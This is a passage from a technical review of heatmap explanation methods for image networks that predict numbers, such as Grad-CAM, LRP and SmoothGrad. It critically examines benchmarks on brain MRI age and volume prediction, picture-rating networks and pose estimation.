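The split alone would not help Grad-CAM. Each term depends on the image only through the predicted age, so its gradients either equal the original ones or are zero, and the map is either unchanged or blank. LRP has the same problem. *XpertAI* therefore trains a substitute for each expert that takes the network's hidden activations as input. Activations are randomly switched off during training to encourage the substitutes to use the same features as the original. Each substitute has its own gradients, so Grad-CAM could in principle produce a separate map for each range, although the experiments used only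 LRP and integrated gradients.

For faces that a network judged to be over 77, ordinary LRP gave the mouth area positive scores, while the explanation relative to 77 gave it negative scores. To check this, the researchers covered parts of each face with the same part of the dataset's average face, which was younger. Covering the eyes consistently lowered the predicted age, but covering the mouth raised it in many cases. This is better evidence than the earlier three faces because it tests the negative scores by changing the image.

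### Sensitivity and attribution

Even with a reference value, a heatmap can show either sensitivity or attribution. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. Attribution is how much an input contributed to the difference between the output and a reference. In the age network, the top-right cell of the first channel has a gradient of 1 but an activation of 0, so the prediction is sensitive to that cell even though the cell contributed nothing to it.

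Higgs and colleagues tested how much the two differ on Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations that weather researchers often use as a simple test case. They trained a network to predict the three variables a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.9999). They could also calculate the system's true sensitivities without the network, because the equations are known. From these sensitivities they built a matching standard for each of three families of methods: plain gradients, attribution with a built-in reference (such as input times gradient and LRP), and attribution with a reference chosen by the user (such as integrated gradients and Shapley values).

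The explanations fell into the same three groups. Plain gradients correlated between −0.08 and 0.02 with the methods that have a built-in reference. Ignoring the signs raised the correlation to as much as 0.35, making different kinds of explanation look more alike. The size of attribution methods' scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with their own standard for all but one LRP rule, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a standard from a different family. A method can therefore look unfaithful because the test measures something different from what the method does.

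The network's accuracy did not show whether it had learned the right relationships. Its explanations agreed least with the equations in the stable parts of the system, where its forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can predict well even when its sensitivities are wrong.

The study didn't include Grad-CAM because Lorenz-63 has only three input numbers and no feature maps. Grad-CAM multiplies activations by gradients, so an inactive cell scores zero however steep its gradient. This makes the method closer to attribution than to sensitivity. Like input times gradient, it has a built-in reference of zero, which here means that every feature map is zero. In the age example, the output in that state is the bias of 40. Averaging the gradients and applying the ReLU can take the map further from a true attribution.

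Whether zero is a sensible reference depends on what it means in the network. Higgs and colleagues point out that Lorenz-63 never visits the all-zero state in its normal motion, so explanations relative to that state are hard to interpret. In a convolutional network with ReLUs, zero at least means that no filter has detected its pattern. In a vision transformer, layer normalisation ensures that a token practically never has zeros in all 768 entries, so a Grad-CAM map computed from the normalised tokens compares the prediction with a state the network has probably never been in. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that studies report the reference along with the heatmap, even when the method fixes it.

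## Testing heatmaps of networks that predict numbers

A reference value defines what a regression heatmap should explain, but it can't show whether the heatmap is correct. To test that, researchers need a network whose source of information they already know. Siegel and colleagues trained such networks, nearly all of them to predict a quantity, on MRI scans of about 45,000 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They then used the networks to compare eight explanation methods.

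They were most interested in Grad-CAM and LRP because brain researchers use them most. In one survey of medical imaging, 23 applications to brain images used Grad-CAM or its predecessor CAM, and 5 used LRP. In another, the counts were 9 and 3.

### Targets with a known location

A network can predict the volume of the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, without using the hippocampus. Brain measurements vary together with head size, age and scanner, so the network may be able to estimate the volume well enough from the ventricles, which are large fluid-filled spaces. If a heatmap highlights the ventricles, the heatmap may be wrong, or the network may actually be relying on them.

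Siegel and colleagues removed this ambiguity by changing the target and leaving the images alone. They began with ten standard measurements, such as the volume of the caudate or the thickness of one fold of the cortex. For each target they collected many other measurements, 99 for deep structures and 444 for the cortex, and left out any that described the target structure itself. Principal component analysis turned these into patterns of shared variation. They then subtracted whatever the patterns could predict:

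$$\tilde t = t-\sum_m \beta_m p_m$$

Here $t$ is the original measurement, $p_m$ is a person's score on pattern $m$, and $\beta_m$ is a fitted weight. The network learned to predict the remainder, $\tilde t$. The researchers chose the number of patterns, which ranged from 15 to 425, by eye, looking for the value that best confined the correlation between target and image to the right structure.

To check the location, they blanked out the structure in every scan and trained new networks on the altered images. For the caudate, the share of variation that the network could predict ($R^2$) fell from 0.88 to 0.03. For nine of the ten targets, it fell to 0.04 or less. For the brain stem, it fell only from 0.77 to 0.31, so part of that signal must lie outside the brain stem.

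Retraining is a weakness in the ROAR test because the new network can switch to other features. Here the new networks found almost no other useful features, so the original networks must have used the area that the researchers removed.

The size of that area is unclear. The margin around the structure is 20 mm in one description of the check and 2 mm in another. With the larger margin, the signal could lie up to 20 mm outside the structure's outline.

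Blanking out the hippocampus can also reduce $R^2$ to zero even when the network also uses the rest of the scan. Suppose a hippocampus measures 5 units, of which 3 reflect overall brain size and 2 are particular to this person's hippocampus. The corrected target is 2. A network can calculate it as 5 − 3, but only if it estimates brain size from the rest of the scan. The rest of the scan can't predict the target on its own, because the correction removed everything it had in common with the hippocampus.

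In this example, brain size is what statisticians call a suppressor variable. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge the issue and argue that explanations in medicine should prioritize the target region. But they also write that any score outside the target region is an error of the explanation method, which doesn't follow if the network used the context. Their benchmark is therefore better evidence of a heatmap's failure to highlight the target than of errors in the other regions it highlights.

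### Missed targets and false positives

For each person, Siegel and colleagues ranked roughly 100 brain regions by the 99th percentile of the scores inside each region. They counted a hit if the target was among the top three, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. They counted a false positive if scores more than 2 cm from the target exceeded the 99th percentile of the scores within 2 cm.

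The table gives both rates in percent. The LRP column shows the range over four sets of propagation rules.

| Target | Grad-CAM hits, last layer | Grad-CAM hits, one stage earlier | SmoothGrad hits | LRP false positives | SmoothGrad false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 71 | 90 | 99 | 11–45 | 1 |
| Putamen, brightness | 0 | 0 | 99 | 26–48 | 1 |
| Caudate, volume | 84 | 8 | 100 | 29–59 | 0 |
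| Hippocampus, volume | 6 | 65 | 99 | 41–72 | 0 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0 | 0 | 99 | 86–99 | 4 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14 | 0 | 100 | 63–86 | 22 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 68 | 4 | 99 | 23–35 | 5 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61 | 18 | 99 | 8–22 | 2 |

SmoothGrad found the target almost every time. At the last layer, Grad-CAM found four of the eight targets in 61% to 84% of people, which is far above chance, so the paper's statement that it "consistently failed" is too strong. But it almost never found the putamen or the insular gyrus. A rate of 0% is below chance, so something must have drawn the maps to other regions.

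LRP highlighted distant regions in every task, often on both sides of the brain. Siegel and colleagues report that input times gradient also performed strongly, but they prefer SmoothGrad because multiplying by the input makes zero brightness the reference, and zero brightness in a brain scan means no brain tissue.

The pattern held in a harder task, in which a network estimated the total volume of white matter lesions. The lesions lie in different places in each person, and a segmentation program had already outlined them. SmoothGrad located them best, and Grad-CAM again did poorly. Repeating the main analyses with a DenseNet-121 instead of a ResNet-50 gave similar results.

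### How SmoothGrad works

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, averages the gradient at the input over several noisy copies of the image:

$$M(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x}\bigg|_{x+\varepsilon_i}$$

Each $\varepsilon_i$ is a new sample of random noise. Siegel and colleagues used 20 copies and a noise level of 0.1. In a network with ReLUs, a tiny change in the image can switch neurons on or off and make the gradient jump. Averaging cancels many of these jumps and leaves what the gradients have in common.

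The resulting map shows how sensitive the prediction is to each part of the input, not how much each part contributed to it. Siegel and colleagues also took absolute values, so the processed maps don't show whether a region raised or lowered the prediction. They also blurred the maps slightly and kept only the top 1% of scores.

This kind of map suits the benchmark because each target is a local measurement, so the prediction should be most sensitive to changes at the measured location. SmoothGrad's success is good evidence that it can find where a network gets its information, but not that it is suitable for dividing a predicted age into contributions.

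### Why Grad-CAM missed some targets

The heatmap's coarse grid may explain why the target structure doesn't rank among the top three. A ResNet's last feature maps are typically 32 times coarser than its input in each direction, so with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 1 mm wide, one cell can span about 3 cm. Small neighbouring structures then get almost the same score, so the target can rank below third even if the brightest cell is the right one.

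Siegel and colleagues tested this by computing Grad-CAM at earlier layers, where the grid is finer. One stage earlier, the hit rate for the hippocampus rose from 6% to 65%, but the rate for the caudate fell from 84% to 8%. The average over all eight targets fell from 38% to 23%. At the two stages before that, the hit rate never exceeded 28% for any target. They conclude that resolution isn't the cause.

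However, moving to an earlier layer makes the grid finer but also leaves more layers between that layer and the output, which makes the averaged gradient a worse summary. This could hide the benefit of the finer grid. Running HiResCAM on the same layers would help to separate the two effects.

Averaging shouldn't be a problem at the last layer of a standard ResNet-50, because Grad-CAM's signed map is exact there, apart from the bias. Something else must cause the misses, plausibly the built-in reference value.

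Suppose a cell over the ventricles adds 5 to the prediction for everybody, and the bias subtracts 5. A cell over the putamen adds 0.5 for some people and subtracts 0.5 for others. All the differences between people come from the putamen, but the map shows 5 at the ventricles and at most 0.5 at the putamen. Where the putamen's contribution is negative, the ReLU removes it from the map. The map correctly divides up the prediction relative to a state in which no filter is active, but it doesn't show why this person differs from others, which is what the user wanted to know.

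This would explain how a hit rate can fall to zero, and why SmoothGrad doesn't have the same problem, since a constant has no gradient. Siegel and colleagues did not test this explanation. One could test it by removing the ReLU and subtracting the average map of all participants from each person's map, which is possible because the scans are aligned.

### Why LRP highlighted unrelated regions

The four LRP rule sets used the ε-rule for the last linear layer. For most other layers they used either the z⁺-rule, which drops negative contributions, or a rule that gives positive contributions twice the weight of negative ones. Siegel and colleagues suggest three ways in which such rules could go wrong on brain scans:

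- They may pull relevance towards sharp edges, such as the boundary between fluid and tissue around the ventricles.
- They neglect evidence that lowers the prediction, which matters in regression.
- Unusually bright or dark voxels may inflate the relevance that reaches them.

The success of input times gradient supports the idea that the rules are at fault, not relevance propagation itself, because in a ReLU network without biases, input times gradient is equivalent to using LRP's basic rule in every layer. But Siegel and colleagues did not vary the three factors separately, so the relative importance of each is unknown. Suppressor variables could also explain some of the extra highlights, but they are less likely to explain bright, concentrated spots on the ventricles and brain stem, because information about overall brain size is spread over the whole scan.

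The finding matters for existing research on brain age. For example, *Towards the Interpretability of Deep Learning Models for Multi-Modal Neuroimaging* (Hofmann, Beyer and colleagues, 2022) applied LRP to groups of convolutional networks trained on scans of 2,637 people aged 18 to 82. Siegel and colleagues think that conclusions from earlier LRP and Grad-CAM studies may need checking with other methods. Their results don't show that any particular earlier map is wrong, since the errors depended on the target and the rules.

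### The opposite ranking on photographs

The same methods ranked in nearly the opposite order on ImageNet. Siegel and colleagues applied them to a two-dimensional ResNet-50 and measured how much of each heatmap fell inside the outlines of 7,769 objects. LRP and Grad-CAM scored well, and SmoothGrad scored worse.

They attribute the reversal to a difference between brain scans and photographs. A dog has clear edges and recognisable parts, which the last layers of a network combine into a whole. A white matter lesion is little more than a group of unusually bright voxels, so it may never become an "object" in the last layer, which Grad-CAM uses to compute its map.

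This may be right, but the two tests also measure different things. For the brain benchmark, the researchers had checked the source of the targets by removing it. The ImageNet test uses outlines drawn around objects, so it measures only plausibility. The objects were also often large, which hides how coarse Grad-CAM's grid is.

The comparison shows that a method can score well for localisation on photographs and still fail on brain scans. The two experiments differed in many ways, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible.

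### Is regression to blame?

The ImageNet network was a classifier, but most of the brain networks did regression, which could itself have caused the failures. Two of the brain tasks allow a partial check. Siegel and colleagues invented two "diseases" by combining pairs of corrected measurements. People had the first disease if their gyrus rectus was large and their caudate small, and the second if their postcentral gyrus was thick and their hippocampus small. The researchers left out people with middling values.

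The networks classified 83% and 80% of people correctly. About 75% of the people were healthy controls, so a network that always answered "healthy" would have been right about 75% of the time. Siegel and colleagues report the same overall pattern across their benchmark, including these tasks, with SmoothGrad doing better than Grad-CAM and LRP. Grad-CAM's problems on brain scans therefore don't seem to be limited to networks that predict numbers.

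But these classifiers were very similar to the regression networks. The researchers made them by adding a sigmoid to a regression head, so each had a single output, which rose for "diseased" and fell for "healthy". Evidence that a person was healthy therefore appeared only as a negative contribution, which the ReLU in Grad-CAM removes. Regression networks have the same problem, and it is the one that causes the most trouble for Grad-CAM. A better test would be to train a network with two outputs, one for each class, on the same labels, or to train a regression network on photographs in which the source of the signal is known.

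### Two accounts of the same brain-age network

The choice of heatmap method can reverse a medical conclusion. Siegel and colleagues trained networks to predict age from brain scans, then compared heatmaps for 142 people who had multiple sclerosis with heatmaps for similar people who didn't. The disease often enlarges the ventricles, which also grow with age.

LRP, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation gave the ventricles more weight in the patients, as if the network counted the effects of the disease as ageing. SmoothGrad, input times gradient and DeepLift (which compares the scan with an average brain) gave them less weight, as if the network had learned to discount the disease. Retraining the network from a different random start produced the same split.

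Siegel and colleagues argue that the two accounts can't both be true. A map of contributions and a map of sensitivity can differ without contradicting each other. For example, enlarged ventricles might already have added many years to the estimate, while enlarging them further would add little. But that doesn't explain the disagreement here, because input times gradient and DeepLift also measure contributions, and they agreed with SmoothGrad.

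The benchmark gives some reason to trust SmoothGrad's maps more. But nobody knows in advance which regions a brain-age network uses, so Siegel and colleagues could only compare the top-ranked regions with 17 that earlier research had linked to ageing. SmoothGrad's maps overlapped well with these 17, which makes the maps plausible.

### Six networks that rate pictures

Disagreement between networks is harder to interpret. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained the head of each of their six authenticity-rating networks ten times, varying the starting weights and training images, and compared the Grad-CAM maps.

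| Network | Correlation with human ratings | Same, after removing picture quality | Correlation between maps from ten trainings | Overlap of top 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| VGG-19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
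| VGG-16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

The maps agreed well within each architecture. Freezing the convolutional layers made this agreement more likely, because all ten versions of a network had the same feature maps for a given picture and differed only in how they weighted the channels.

The VGG networks also show that a stable map can explain a prediction of the wrong property. People's ratings of authenticity and picture quality were closely correlated (0.84). After the researchers removed the part of the authenticity ratings that quality could explain, the VGG networks could predict almost none of what remained. Their highly consistent maps were therefore explaining predictions of quality.

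Grad-CAM's maps agreed only weakly to moderately between architectures on average, although the agreement was strong for some pictures. Re Depaolini and Hasson also blanked out small squares of each picture and recorded how the predicted rating changed. Correlations between architectures were near zero for these maps, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks. Correlations were also low for LIME.

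These results don't prove that any of the maps is unfaithful, because two networks can make similar predictions from different evidence. If one network estimates age from wrinkles and another from grey hair, their estimates will often agree, but faithful heatmaps should highlight different parts of the face. The results from blanking out squares suggest that the networks did differ, because that method measures each network's response directly. But it is noisy, because the smallest squares were only three pixels wide.

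Agreement wouldn't prove faithfulness either, because a method with a bias towards the centre of the picture could produce similar maps for every network. But the disagreement does undermine the use of a single network's heatmap to explain how people judge pictures, as Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude. They also found no significant link between how consistent the maps were for a picture and how accurately the networks rated it.

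Disagreement between two methods is more informative when both explain the same predictor, because the predictor relies on the same evidence in both cases. Averaging the predictions of 60 networks raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.73. For this combined predictor, maps from LIME and from blanking out squares correlated with each other at only about 0.5 to 0.6. The disagreement must come from the methods, but it doesn't show which was more accurate.

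### Covering the markers in pose estimation

Govi and colleagues could check their heatmaps by changing the image. They tested the pose-estimation network EfficientPose on Linemod, a standard set of photographs in which the object stands on a board, surrounded by printed black-and-white markers. The dataset's creators used these markers to calculate the correct poses, but a robot in a factory would not have the markers.

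The researchers covered the markers with a black square and tested the network again. They also trained new networks on the covered images. The table shows the percentage of correct poses. The measure for the glue bottle is more lenient because the bottle is symmetrical.

| Object | Trained with markers, tested with markers | Trained with markers, tested with markers covered | Trained with markers covered, tested with markers covered | Trained with markers covered, tested with markers |
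|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy ape | 87.7 | 1.6 | 88.5 | 0.0 |
| Can | 98.5 | 3.2 | 99.2 | 16.7 |
| Glue bottle | 100 | 30.3 | 100 | 40.8 |

The original networks clearly depended on the object's surroundings. Their Grad-CAM maps highlighted both the toy and the markers for the ape, and the markers but not the bottle for the glue bottle. The drop in accuracy suggests that these maps were largely right, even though they looked odd.

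The match was only rough. The map for the can highlighted a large area that included the can itself, so it didn't single out the markers, yet covering the markers ruined almost every prediction. Govi and colleagues judged the maps by eye and didn't measure how much of each map fell on the markers. They also didn't try covering an area of the same size elsewhere, a control that DeGrave and colleagues had used in their X-ray experiment. Without it, part of the drop in accuracy could be a reaction to an unfamiliar black shape.

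The new networks were just as accurate without the markers, but they may have learned another shortcut. The researchers placed the black square using the object's true position and rotation, so the square's outline revealed both. They interpret the new heatmaps for the glue bottle as a sign that the network did use the square's edges. The heatmaps for the ape highlighted other objects in the background.

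Some heatmaps were blank when the original network processed images with covered markers. The network sometimes failed to detect the object at all in these images, so the problem may lie in the output that the researchers were trying to explain. Govi and colleagues suggest that the constant black pixels made the gradients zero. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient depends on how the prediction would respond if the pixels changed, and it can be nonzero even where they are constant.

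### Transformers that predict numbers

All the networks in these three studies were convolutional. Siegel and colleagues left transformers out because of the computation they require. There is little direct evidence for transformers with a regression output.

In *Do Transformers and CNNs Learn Different Concepts of Brain Age?*, Siegel, Kainmueller and colleagues (2025) trained two vision transformers and a ResNet-50 to predict age from 46,381 brain scans. The better transformer, a Swin, had an average error of 2.67 years, compared with 2.66 for the ResNet. The researchers wanted to know whether the architectures relied on different signs of ageing, so the study was a good opportunity to compare heatmaps. However, they decided against examining the features directly because they considered the available methods unreliable.

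The researchers instead compared how much each network overestimated the age of people with conditions such as multiple sclerosis and Parkinson's disease. The architectures gave similar results, which the researchers found reassuring. These results are indirect evidence about which brain regions the networks use. Many regions change together with age, so two networks could use different ones and still make similar errors.

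In *BrainRotViT*, Jalal, Rahman and colleagues (2025) produced heatmaps for a model that predicts a person's age from a brain scan. A vision transformer turns each of 160 slices of the scan into a vector of 768 numbers, and a small convolutional network predicts the age from all the vectors. The average error was 3.34 years.

To make a map, they used Guided Backpropagation to find which entries of each slice's vector raised the predicted age. They multiplied the result by each patch token and summed the products to get one score per patch. They then multiplied each score by the CLS token's attention to that patch in the last block, and averaged the maps across participants.

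Several steps in this procedure are doubtful. Guided Backpropagation failed the randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues, and it discards negative gradients, so it removes evidence for a younger age. Comparing patch tokens with the gradient for the whole slice shows which tokens point in a similar direction, but not which the network used. The attention weights partly correct for this but leave out the contents of the value vectors.

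Jalal and colleagues support the maps by comparing them with published research on ageing. The maps highlighted the cerebellum and the temporal lobes, which agrees with earlier studies. The frontal cortex was barely highlighted except in people aged 10 to 20, although earlier studies describe it as especially prone to ageing. The researchers present this mismatch as a new perspective on how the brain ages. But the comparison can't reveal an unfaithful map if they count agreement as support for the maps and disagreement as a discovery.

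Other work on regression transformers only partly fills the gap. Brocki and colleagues gave plausible examples for lung nodules. *Explaining RhythmFormer* went further by measuring the effect of removing parts of the input.

The corrected brain measurements would allow a stricter test, because the location of their signal doesn't depend on the network's architecture. A researcher could train a vision transformer on the same targets and count how often each version of Grad-CAM highlights the right region. Siegel and colleagues list transformers among the architectures that still need this kind of validation.
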